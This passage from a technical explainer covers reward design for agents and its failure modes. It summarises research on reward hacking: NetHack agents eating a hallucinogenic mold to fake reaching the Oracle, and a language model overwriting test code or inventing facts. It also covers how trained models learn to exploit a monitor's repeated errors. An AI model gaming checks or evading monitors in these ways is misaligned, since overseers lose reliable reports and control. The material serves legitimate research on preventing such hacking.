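The hardest task in these experiments was finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The environment gives a reward of 50 when the agent reaches her and nothing before that. With Motif's reward added to the environment's, agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes. No earlier method had come close to that rate without human demonstrations.

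In their successful runs, the agents almost never left the first level. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While the agent hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other characters. The agent then stood peacefully beside a monster, even one that was attacking it, until the monster appeared on the screen as the Oracle. The environment checked for success using what the screen displayed, so it counted the task as complete.

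Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises them together. Agents trained only on the environment reward never discovered the trick. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and these skills let it reach a flaw in the task reward.

This is reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the environment's check was wrong. It still matters to a designer who wants to repair a proxy goal and believes the environment reward is correct, because that belief may rest on the behaviour of agents too weak to find the reward's flaws. A judge-derived reward that makes the agent more capable can expose those flaws, even if every judgement is sensible.

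The judge could hardly have caught the problem, because it compared pairs of short messages with no access to the episodes themselves. A judge given whole trajectories, or even a summary stating which level the agent had reached, would have been much more likely to catch it.

Agents also stopped using the trick after a small change in the prompt. The second prompt meant nearly the same thing but asked Llama to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message most likely to show improvement. Agents trained on Llama's new preferences went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. On the ordinary score task, the two prompts gave similar results. Reading a prompt, or testing it on an easy task, may therefore reveal little about how agents will behave when its reward is combined with another. When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, agents trained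 with the original prompt still solved the task, though less often.

### Updating the reward model while the agent learns

Motif needs a varied collection of screens before training starts, and it obtained one by first training other agents on the game score for a billion steps. Relying on the score defeats part of the purpose of the method, which is to train agents where no such reward exists. Zheng and colleagues removed the collection stage with ONI, a system that labels the agent's own experience during training.

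A language model runs on a separate machine and labels the newest messages first. The agent never waits for it. ONI kept about 80–95% of its normal training speed this way, although the language model labelled only about one screen in 2,500. The researchers compared three ways of turning the labels into rewards:

- *Retrieval* stores whether the language model called each message helpful, and pays 1 if it did. Messages without a label earn nothing.
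- *Classification* trains a network on the same labels, so that it can also reward messages the language model has not seen.
- *Ranking* trains a reward model on pairwise preferences, as in Motif.

All three versions divide the reward by a power of the message count. Classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks, but did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval usually performed almost as well as classification. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval became much worse but classification hardly changed, so the network was generalising usefully. Ranking had no significant advantage over classification, although it can express degrees of preference. The researchers suspect that it would help more in settings with more varied messages.

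The gap on the Oracle task is hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues kept the task even though they knew agents could hack it, so a lower success rate there might mean that fewer agents learned to hallucinate.

The method can fail if the judge labels the wrong mix of examples. The ranking version failed to learn when the researchers stored each distinct message only once. There were about 70,000 distinct messages, so the blank message, which the agent sees constantly, appeared in very few comparisons. The researchers think this made the reward for such common messages unreliable. Storing every message as often as it occurred solved the problem.

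The same finding points to a risk in using ONI's approach on a proxy goal. Suppose the mouse trains in mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the judge keeps labelling its latest paths. Nearly every new label is then an approval of a path that ends in the corner. As these labels accumulate, they far outnumber the earlier ones from separating mazes, and the reward model may learn the proxy. A designer who updates the reward model should therefore keep running the current agent in separating situations and hold those trajectories at a fixed share of the data.

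| | Direct judging | Motif | ONI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the judge works | After each episode, or in advance for a small set of outcomes | Before training | During training |
| Amount judged | Every episode | 500,000 pairs of messages | About 810,000 messages |
| Behaviour the judge hasn't seen | Does not arise if every episode is judged | The reward model extrapolates | The reward model extrapolates until new labels arrive |
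| Main danger for a proxy goal | Each error reaches the agent | The data go out of date as the agent changes | New data come from confounded levels |

When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif on the score and Oracle tasks, they found no significant difference between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With Llama 2, the larger model had been clearly better. Judging short NetHack messages had apparently become easy for small models by 2024. *MaestroMotif* (2025) continues the work on Motif by using AI feedback to design skills.

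### What preferences leave undetermined

Many rewards can fit the same preferences equally well, and some of them teach the agent to do the wrong thing. The simplest case is a constant added to the reward at every step. If two trajectories both last 50 steps, an extra 0.1 per step adds 5 to each total. The difference between the totals stays the same, so comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't determine the constant.

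The agent's episodes may differ in length. Suppose the reward model gives a path that reaches the cheese 2 more than one that doesn't, and also happens to add 0.1 per step. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that reaches the cheese in 20 steps and ends the episode receives 2 + 2 = 4, while one that wanders for 50 steps without reaching it receives 5. The reward model fits every comparison it was trained on, but it gives the mouse more reward for staying away from the cheese.

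Including trajectories of different lengths gives the reward model evidence about the constant, but it also lets the model use length to predict the judgements. If successful paths are usually shorter, the model may learn a small penalty for every step. This penalty is harmless in a maze where only reaching the cheese can end an episode early, but in a game where the agent can die, it encourages the agent to die quickly.

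Giving the whole score at the end of the episode avoids the problem, but the agent then loses the step-by-step guidance. Otherwise, it helps to choose the constant so that, for example, an idle step receives 0, and to check before training that a long, aimless path receives less total reward than a short, successful one.

Preferences also don't determine how a path's total reward is divided among its steps. A path worth 2 might earn all of it on the final step or 0.1 on each of twenty steps. How the fitted network divides the total depends on which features of the states make the preferences easiest to predict.

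The size of a difference in reward reflects how consistently the judge prefers one option, not how important the difference is. In the Bradley-Terry formula, if the judge prefers one option 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1, and if it does so 99% of the time, the difference is about 4.6. A trivial advantage that the judge always detects, such as a slightly shorter route, can therefore receive a larger reward than an important one that it often misjudges. If the judge is perfectly consistent, a larger difference always fits its judgements better, so the final size depends on when the fitting stops.

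### Reward models that learn a proxy of their own

The danger is greatest when an irrelevant feature predicts the judge's preferences well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated the preferences from each task's true reward, so an unreliable judge could not explain any failure. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 pairs of trajectories, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

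| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In nearly all the example trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon that went past the mouth scored better than one that stopped at it. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

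The robots did very well on the reward they were given, so poor training doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the spinning robot earned 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the robot that had learned to reach the target. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in its test pairs. But once the robot began to optimise the reward, it produced movements unlike any in those pairs, and the model scored them too highly.

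*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion*. It closely resembles goal misgeneralisation, but the mistake occurs in the reward model rather than in the agent. Using a reward model to repair a proxy goal therefore adds a second place where a proxy can form.

High accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that a reward model will produce a good policy, because those pairs usually contain the same coincidences as the training pairs. Some reward models in these experiments had more than 99% test accuracy and still produced poor policies. Removing irrelevant inputs helped much more. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the action, and removing the arm's joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the robot's performance.

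For the mouse, the irrelevant input is its position in the maze. The designer can't delete this information because the reward model needs to know where the walls are, but rotating or reflecting each maze together with its path would make the position less useful as a clue. The top right corner becomes a different corner, but whether the path reaches the cheese doesn't change, so the judge's preference stays valid. Each labelled pair yields eight versions without further judging.

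A simple test of whether the reward model has learned about the cheese is to take a path that ends at the cheese, move the cheese elsewhere without changing the path, and compute the reward again. If the reward hardly changes, the model is rewarding something else. Tien and colleagues also recommend broad data and repeated or targeted requests for feedback, which can help the learner separate real causes from coincidences.

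Language model judges also introduce spurious correlations. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama tended to prefer longer messages, and a reward model trained on such preferences can easily learn to reward length. When Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model to score written reasoning in *Correct Is Not Enough*, they included long passages of filler with low scores in the training data so that length alone would not predict a high reward.

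### Scores that give the agent nothing to learn

A reward can avoid all these errors and still be useless if it isn't informative. A reward's *informativeness* is how well it distinguishes between the behaviours the agent actually produces, which is different from its average accuracy. If every path the mouse takes earns the same reward, the mouse has no reason to prefer one path to another.

Han and colleagues prove a simple version of this for a system in which one language model, the planner, writes reasoning and another uses it to answer a problem. Let $q_i$ be the probability of a correct answer with reasoning $i$, $q_0$ the probability without any reasoning, and $s_i$ a judge's score for the reasoning. The planner's expected reward is

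$$\tfrac12 q_i + \tfrac12 s_i\,(q_i - q_0).$$

If the judge gives every piece of reasoning for a problem the same score $c$, this becomes

$$\tfrac12(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac12 c\,q_0.$$

The last term is the same for all of them and $\tfrac12(1+c)$ is positive, so the reward ranks the reasoning exactly as $q_i$ does, and the judge does not affect the ranking.

That study trained its model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

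Here is how this would work for four paths through the same maze, with an environment reward of 1 for the cheese and an equal mixture of this reward and the judge's score:

| Path | Environment reward | Advantage, environment only | Constant judge: score | Advantage, mixture | Varied judge: score | Advantage, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese and gets it | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.31 |
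| Comes across the cheese on the way to the corner | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.4 | +0.53 |
| Heads for the cheese but runs out of time | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.6 | −0.53 |
| Takes another route to the corner and misses the cheese | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.0 | −1.31 |

The constant judge doesn't change any of the advantages, but the varied judge gives the first path a higher advantage than the second, which the environment reward alone does not do. PPO, which trained the mouse, doesn't use groups, but its critic has a similar effect. The critic learns to predict any reward that the mouse receives regardless of its actions, and that reward then stops affecting training.

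A judge that gives nearly constant scores can be worse than one that gives identical scores. If an agent trains on the judge's scores alone and they are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the first three paths get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 into a strong penalty. If the 0.9 was a random error, training will discourage a good path.

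This kind of saturation occurs in practice. When Han and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter language model to score reasoning directly, it gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 samples. The resulting system solved 51.5% of programming problems, compared with 54.9% for a system that used a trained reward model and 52.3% for one that used no quality score. The difference between 51.5% and 52.3% could easily be chance, but the direct judge showed no benefit.

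The comparison doesn't show that trained reward models are always better than direct judges, because a stronger judge, or one that compared the candidates side by side, might have used more of the scale. The reward model had learned from groups that each contained one good piece of reasoning and several versions with a deliberately inserted flaw, all for the same problem. On new maths problems, it scored the good version above a flawed one in 99% of pairs. Its practice at telling apart close alternatives probably helped, and a designer needs a reward that can do the same when a mouse's paths differ by only a few squares.

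### Measuring spread on the agent's own rollouts

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general result about training language models with a reward model. If the reward varies little across the initial policy's outputs, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly, because small changes to the policy barely change the expected reward. A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. The result also implies that no reward model is best for every policy, since the same model may give varied rewards to one policy's outputs and nearly uniform rewards to another's.

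For example, suppose a perfect judge gives the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the mouse reaches the cheese in half of its rollouts in a maze, the variance of the reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If it goes to the corner so reliably that it reaches the cheese in only one rollout in twenty, the variance is $0.05 \times 0.95$, or about 0.05. The mouse with the stronger proxy goal learns much less from the judge's rewards, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

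It is important to measure the spread *within* each level. Write $\theta$ for a level and $R_J(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The overall variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_J) = \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[R_J \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(R_J \mid \theta)\big].$$

The first part reflects differences between mazes, which the mouse can't control. The mouse can learn only from the second part. If it always goes to the corner, and the cheese lies on its way in half of the mazes, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a large overall variance of 0.25 and ranks every pair of successful and unsuccessful paths correctly. But all rollouts in the same maze earn the same reward, so the second part is 0 and the mouse learns nothing. The maze experiment compared paths through different mazes, so the reward model's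 accuracy there could have come largely from differences between mazes.

To measure the second part, a designer can run the current agent several times in each of a hundred or so training levels, with the same randomness in its actions as during training. The designer then computes the variance of $R_J$ within each level and averages these variances over the levels. A reliable average requires many levels, because eight rollouts per level will often miss rare behaviour. If the mouse goes for the cheese in 5% of rollouts, all eight will miss it about two thirds of the time. The designer has to measure the reward as the agent receives it, after any rescaling, because multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 without adding information.

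Some of the spread may be noise. With a direct judge, the designer can score the same trajectories twice, and half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates how much of the variance comes from the judge's inconsistency. This doesn't work for a reward model, which normally gives the same trajectory the same reward every time, even if that reward is wrong. A better check for both direct judges and reward models is to label some rollouts by the goal they appear to pursue, then compare the average rewards of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking paths through the same maze.

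If the spread is close to zero in nearly all training levels, a more accurate judge won't help. The agent needs levels that separate the goals, or more randomness in its actions so that it sometimes tries the alternative. The designer should also repeat the measurement periodically, because the spread normally shrinks during training as the agent settles on one behaviour. That behaviour may be the intended one or a proxy that the reward can no longer correct.

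## Combining the judge's reward with the environment's reward

Even if a judge-derived reward separates cheese-seeking from corner-seeking paths, it may not change the mouse's goal, because the outcome also depends on how the designer combines it with the environment reward. The table lists the usual options, where $w$ is a weight, $p$ is the size of a penalty, and $u$ is a score that is high when the judge's output suggests the agent is pursuing the proxy.

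| Form | What the agent trains on | Can it change which policies are best? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | $R_J$ alone | Yes |
| Weighted mixture | $\lambda R_J + (1-\lambda)R$ | Yes |
| Added bonus | $R + wR_J$ | Yes |
| Penalty above a threshold | $R - p$ if $u$ exceeds a cut-off, otherwise $R$ | Yes |
| Dropping flagged episodes | $R$, with flagged episodes left out of the update | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | $R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | No |

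Replacement throws away a reward that is correct. This makes sense if the designer can't compute the environment reward, or expects it to outweigh the judge. The mixture and the bonus are the same method on different scales, since

$$\lambda R_J + (1-\lambda)R = (1-\lambda)\left[R + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}R_J\right].$$

A mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ is therefore a bonus with a weight of 1, and one with $\lambda = 0.9$ has a weight of 9. The factor in front, $1 - \lambda$, has no effect if the training code normalises rewards. In the maze experiment, the judge's reward had much less influence than the environment's in the equal mixture. The two would have had equal influence with a weight of about 5, or $\lambda$ of about 0.83.

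Penalizing only episodes where the judge's score passes a threshold avoids reacting to small differences in the score, which may be noise, and leaves the reward for most episodes unchanged. Dropping flagged episodes is milder, because the agent neither gains nor loses from them. Potential-based shaping is the safest option if the judge is unreliable, because it doesn't change which policies are optimal under the environment's reward. For the same reason, it can't correct a proxy goal whose optimal policy is already wrong.

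### Why potential-based shaping cannot remove a proxy goal

A potential function $\Phi$ scores how promising each state is, for example by how close the mouse is to the cheese. At each step, the agent receives the change in potential as a shaping reward. Suppose an episode passes through states with potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and finally 0. Without discounting, the shaping rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8, which add up to −0.2. A more erratic path from the same start, with potentials of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, gives rewards of 0.7, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.6, which also add up to −0.2.

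The totals match because every potential between the first and the last enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With discounting, the sum over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, and the agent can't influence where it starts. Every path from the same start therefore gets the same total shaping reward, so the best policies stay the best. A mouse that shuffles back and forth near the cheese gains nothing from shaping, because each step away subtracts the reward that the step closer added.

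Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, credit the guarantee to a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues. They add a condition from later work, that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Code can easily break this condition, for example by setting the potential to zero when the mouse eats the cheese but not when time runs out. Shaping then favours waiting over finishing the task. A mouse that starts at a potential of 0.2 receives a total of −0.2 from shaping if it eats the cheese, but 0.6 if it waits beside the cheese, at a potential of 0.8, until time runs out.

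The same guarantee prevents potential-based shaping from correcting a proxy goal. If going to the corner and going to the cheese are both optimal in the training mazes, both remain optimal after shaping, however good the judge is. Shaping also doesn't widen the gap if the proxy is slightly worse. If a corner-seeking mouse gets 0.03 less on average than a cheese-seeking mouse under the environment reward, it still gets exactly 0.03 less after shaping, because the shaping term lowers both mice's expected returns by the same amount.

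Potentials can change the order in which the agent learns things. If the cheese is to the left of a fork and the corner is to the right, the mouse gets a reward for its first step to the left and doesn't have to find the cheese by chance. It might then learn to seek cheese before it forms a habit of going to the corner. Brown and Young's finding that preferences from early training persist suggests that this order matters. But a mouse that needs repair already has the habit, and when the cheese is in the corner, the potential rises along the same path whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner.

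To correct the goal, the designer needs either a reward that ranks behaviours differently from the environment's reward or training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. Suppose the cheese lies on the only route to the corner and the mouse can walk on after collecting it. The environment gives the same reward whether the mouse stops at the cheese or continues to the corner. A judge's bonus for stopping would break that tie, but potential-based shaping would preserve it. If the training levels separate the goals, the environment's reward already favours the cheese, and potentials can safely speed up learning.

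### Potentials from unreliable judges

Müller and Kudenko tested how tolerant potential-based shaping is to error. They trained simulated robot arms on seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave. The environment gave a reward of 1 only while the object was in its goal position. A small vision-language model chose which of two images was closer to the goal. The researchers fitted a network to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and used it to supply the potential. They kept the potential below 0.9, less than the goal reward, so a step into the goal position always earned a positive total.

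The labels were only 47.7% to 75.3% accurate, and always choosing the image in the same position would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image in 81% to 94% of comparisons. Shaping still sped up learning compared with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. When the researchers instead added a reward learned from such labels directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in that comparison. They ran each configuration five times.

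They then replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set. The robot learned to open the door even when every label was wrong, although at first it did worse than with no shaping. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. Under potential-based shaping, a bad judge can therefore slow training, but it can't change which policy is optimal. This also means a good judge can't correct a proxy goal, because the policy that is optimal for the proxy stays optimal after shaping.

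Some methods deliberately give up the guarantee. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge how much progress an agent has made on tasks in two text-based environments. On average, seven models picked the more advanced of two partly finished attempts 92.5% of the time. The researchers compute a potential by placing each attempt on a scale of milestones from 0 to 1. They then discount future shaping rewards by an extra factor $\rho$, so that the potentials no longer cancel.

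For example, take $\gamma = 1$ and two successful attempts with potentials of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, 0, 0.5, 1. With $\rho = 1$, shaping adds a total of 1 to each. With $\rho = 0.5$, it adds $0.5 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.625$ to the attempt that made progress earlier and $0 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375$ to the other, so the judge can change which ranks higher. Even with $\rho = 1$, the judge's rating of the last state stays in the return because the final potential isn't zero.

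This method raised success rates by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points compared with training on the outcome alone, in all six combinations of model and environment, with three seeds each. Part of the gain may have come from giving each step its own advantage, since the comparison method gave every step in a trajectory the same one.

This kind of reward could in principle correct a proxy goal, but it could also reinforce one. Zhao and colleagues build each ladder from the task description and one successful expert trajectory. If the expert's run came from an ordinary training maze, "reached the top right corner" might become one of the ladder's milestones. The judge would then reward corner-seeking even if it accurately compared every attempt with the ladder.

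### Correcting step-level rewards

Language models trained on maths or exam questions often receive a reward for a correct final answer, plus rewards from a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the two conflict. For example, if each approved step and a correct answer earn 1 each, a correct answer after three good steps earns 4 in total, while a wrong answer after eight plausible steps earns 8.

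The researchers analysed about 84,000 existing trajectories for 5,750 questions, with every step labelled 1 or −1. For each question, they found the highest combined reward of any trajectory and checked whether the correct answers, and only those, reached it.

| Reward | Wrong answer at the maximum | Correct answer below the maximum | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 3.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% |
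| DELTA, an earlier correction | 13.5% | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Forbes and colleagues adapted the last two methods to language models. They analysed a dataset, so their results show which answers receive higher rewards, but not what a model would learn from those rewards.

The errors in the table aren't equally serious. A wrong answer at the maximum pushes training towards wrong answers, whereas many of the correct answers below the maximum are probably there only because another correct answer had more approved steps. Under GRM and ADOPS, all correct answers to a question tie for first place, which is right if the designer only wants correctness. But a designer with a proxy goal wants the judge to choose between two behaviours that tie under the environment reward.

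GRM does this by subtracting the episode's average step reward $\bar F$ from each step reward $F_t$, without discounting:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F.$$

If the step rewards are +1, +1, −1 and +1, subtracting their average of 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The third step still has the lowest reward, which may help the agent learn faster. But the new rewards sum to zero in every episode, so long answers no longer gain from their length.

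The subtraction also removes any score for the trajectory as a whole. Suppose a judge gives −1 to a four-step path because the mouse was heading for the corner. If the mouse receives this score at the end, the rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1 become 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, which total zero. If the score is spread evenly, each step receives −0.25 and the subtraction turns all four into zero. A path that the judge scored positively would also total zero. The method therefore suits a judge that helps the agent reach a goal the environment already rewards correctly, but not one meant to identify which goal the agent was pursuing.

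### Bonuses that drown out the task

Giving up the guarantee has its own dangers, which are easy to see when a language model writes the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards as short Python functions for agents in small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

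Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. Even a bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to 10 over 500 steps, as much as the reward for the cheese in the maze game. The small constant that a reward model may add at every step can have the same effect. Potential-based shaping would have given no net reward for a complete circle, because the agent ends in the state where it began. Giving each bonus only once per episode also prevents it from accumulating, though the bonus can still change which path is best.

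They compared five ways of training with PPO, using ten seeds for each. The table leaves out one of them, a general bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The language model produced the revised functions by rewriting its code up to three times, each time after receiving the results of a short trial run.

| Task | No shaping | Written in one attempt | Revised after trial runs | Written by people |
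|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The figures are success rates at the end of training. On LavaGap and FourRooms, all three kinds of shaping did worse than no shaping, so a plausible bonus can harm an agent that was already learning. The success rates of the one-attempt functions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points on DoorKey-8×8.

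The gains from revision are hard to interpret because the revising model also received a list of common mistakes that the one-attempt model did not. When Wang and colleagues gave both the same list and a full description of the environment, none of the six comparisons (three language models on two tasks) showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. On KeyCorridor, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 52.1% with one attempt and 46.5% after revision. Warning the model about flooding at the start may therefore achieve much of what the trial runs do.

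### How large a penalty needs to be

The most detailed evidence on weights comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. It concerns reward hacking in language models, so it applies to proxy goals only by analogy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with known flaws:

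- In the coding environment, the model earns 3 for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can overwrite the function that runs the tests.
- In the medical chat environment, it earns 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, but also 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion.
- In the biography environment, the reward gives double weight to detail, so the model can raise its score by inventing facts.

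During training, a monitor checked for the exploit using either a language model judge or a probe, which is a small network that reads the trained model's internal activations. By default, the model received a penalty equal to the correctness reward whenever the monitor's score passed a threshold. The researchers ran every set-up with ten seeds. In the coding environment, the model learned the exploit in most runs despite the penalty, with either monitor.

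In that setting, a penalty has to make an exploit earn less than an honest attempt. Without a penalty, a successful exploit earns $3 + 0.5 = 3.5$. An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time, so it earns about $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 = 1.55$ on average. If the penalty is 3 and a monitor is right 90% of the time, false alarms reduce the honest value to about $1.55 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$, and detection reduces the exploit's value to $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$, so honest work earns more. Wong and colleagues give the same two values.

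More generally, if the monitor detects a share $d$ of exploits and the penalty is $p$, the exploit stops being worthwhile when

$$3.5 - dp < 1.25, \quad \text{or} \quad d > \frac{2.25}{p}.$$

This holds the honest value fixed at 1.25. In practice, a larger penalty also means that each false alarm takes more reward away from an honest attempt, so the last column of the table gives the requirement when 10% of honest attempts trigger false alarms.

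| Penalty | Detection needed, honest value fixed | Detection needed, with costlier false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (half the correctness reward) | Impossible (150%) | Impossible (140%) |
| 3 (equal to it) | 75% | 75% |
| 6 (twice it) | 37.5% | 42.5% |

At a penalty of 1.5, even a perfect monitor leaves the exploit worth 2, which is more than honest work. Before training, the language model judge caught 67.3% of exploits and raised false alarms on 3.5% of honest answers. This was just short of the 68.5% detection rate needed at a penalty of 3 with that false alarm rate. The probe caught 51% and fell well short. At a penalty of 6, both would have been good enough if their detection rates had held.

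The experiments partly support this. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 in the coding environment, using probes as monitors. The weakest did nothing to stop the exploit, and stronger ones suppressed it more. But strong penalties sometimes ruined the run. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, with a maximum of 6, the model stopped giving correct answers in 40% of runs.

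An honest attempt has an expected value of 1.55 before the penalty, which helps to explain this. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for almost every answer, because the monitor rarely gives a score of exactly zero. With a maximum penalty of 6, an honest attempt has a negative expected value once its average monitor score exceeds about 0.26, and an agent can then do better by not attempting the problem. The penalty therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and false alarms lower the upper limit. A penalty applied only above a threshold score is safer in this respect, because it leaves most honest answers unpenalized.

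Making honest work more rewarding also makes the exploit less attractive. If the model could solve half of the problems, the honest value in the same calculation would rise from 1.25 to 1.70, and the detection rate needed at a penalty of 3 would fall from 75% to 60%. Wong and colleagues found that, without a monitor, all ten runs on hard problems learned the exploit, compared with six out of ten when the training set included easier problems. For the mouse, the equivalent would be to include separating mazes in which the cheese is easy to reach.

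### Dropping episodes instead of penalising them

A penalty can ruin training, but leaving suspicious episodes out of the update instead does not always prevent reward hacking. In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues dropped every episode that met their definition of reward hacking, using the true labels rather than a fallible monitor, and the model still learned the exploit in four of ten runs.

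The definition covered only answers that both overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Answers that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so training encouraged overwriting along with the solution. Dropping the episodes that met the definition kept them from encouraging overwriting, but did not discourage it.

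The same mistake is easy to make with a proxy goal. If the designer drops every episode in which the mouse reaches the corner and misses the cheese, the remaining episodes will still include some in which the mouse came across the cheese on its way to the corner, and training will reinforce the whole path. To avoid this, the judge would have to flag corner-seeking even when the mouse gets the cheese, which is impossible when the cheese is in the corner. A penalty at least discourages corner-seeking in the mazes where the judge can recognise it.

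### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

The break-even calculation assumes that the detection rate stays constant throughout training. Wong and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating monitors that made purely random errors. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes, so the policy can learn to exploit them to avoid the penalty while keeping the behaviour it was meant to remove.

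Four language model judges had broadly similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy once the model trained against them. GLM 5.1 initially caught 67.0% of exploits and Qwen3 235B caught 67.3%. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Asking the judges to reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

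A second judge offers limited protection. In three of the runs that used Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs.

Wong and colleagues then combined a lower threshold, easier training examples and a more capable judge in the other two environments. In medical chat, the model agreed with patients' mistakes 23.2 percentage points less often than without a monitor, and about as often as a model trained without the flaw. In the biography environment, the rate of inventing facts fell by 86.2 points, although the original judge had made no difference. The same approach with a probe lowered it by only 9 points.

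### Setting the weight for a proxy goal

The penalty is easier to set for a proxy goal than for an exploit. The exploit in the coding environment earned more reward than honest work, so the penalty had to overcome a gap of about 2. Going to the corner never earns more reward than going to the cheese, so the penalty only has to make the difference large enough to affect training.

The earlier calculation with separating levels can be adapted to show how large that is. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of training mazes that separate the goals, and corner-seeking costs 1 in each of them under the environment reward. Let $d$ be the judge's chance of flagging a corner-seeking path and $f$ its chance of flagging a cheese-seeking one. In the other mazes, both mice take the same paths, so the judge flags them equally often and the penalty makes no difference between them. The average cost of corner-seeking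 is then

$$\alpha\,[\,1 + (d-f)\,p\,],$$

and it has to exceed the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 2\%$, a judge with $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ needs a penalty above 2.5.

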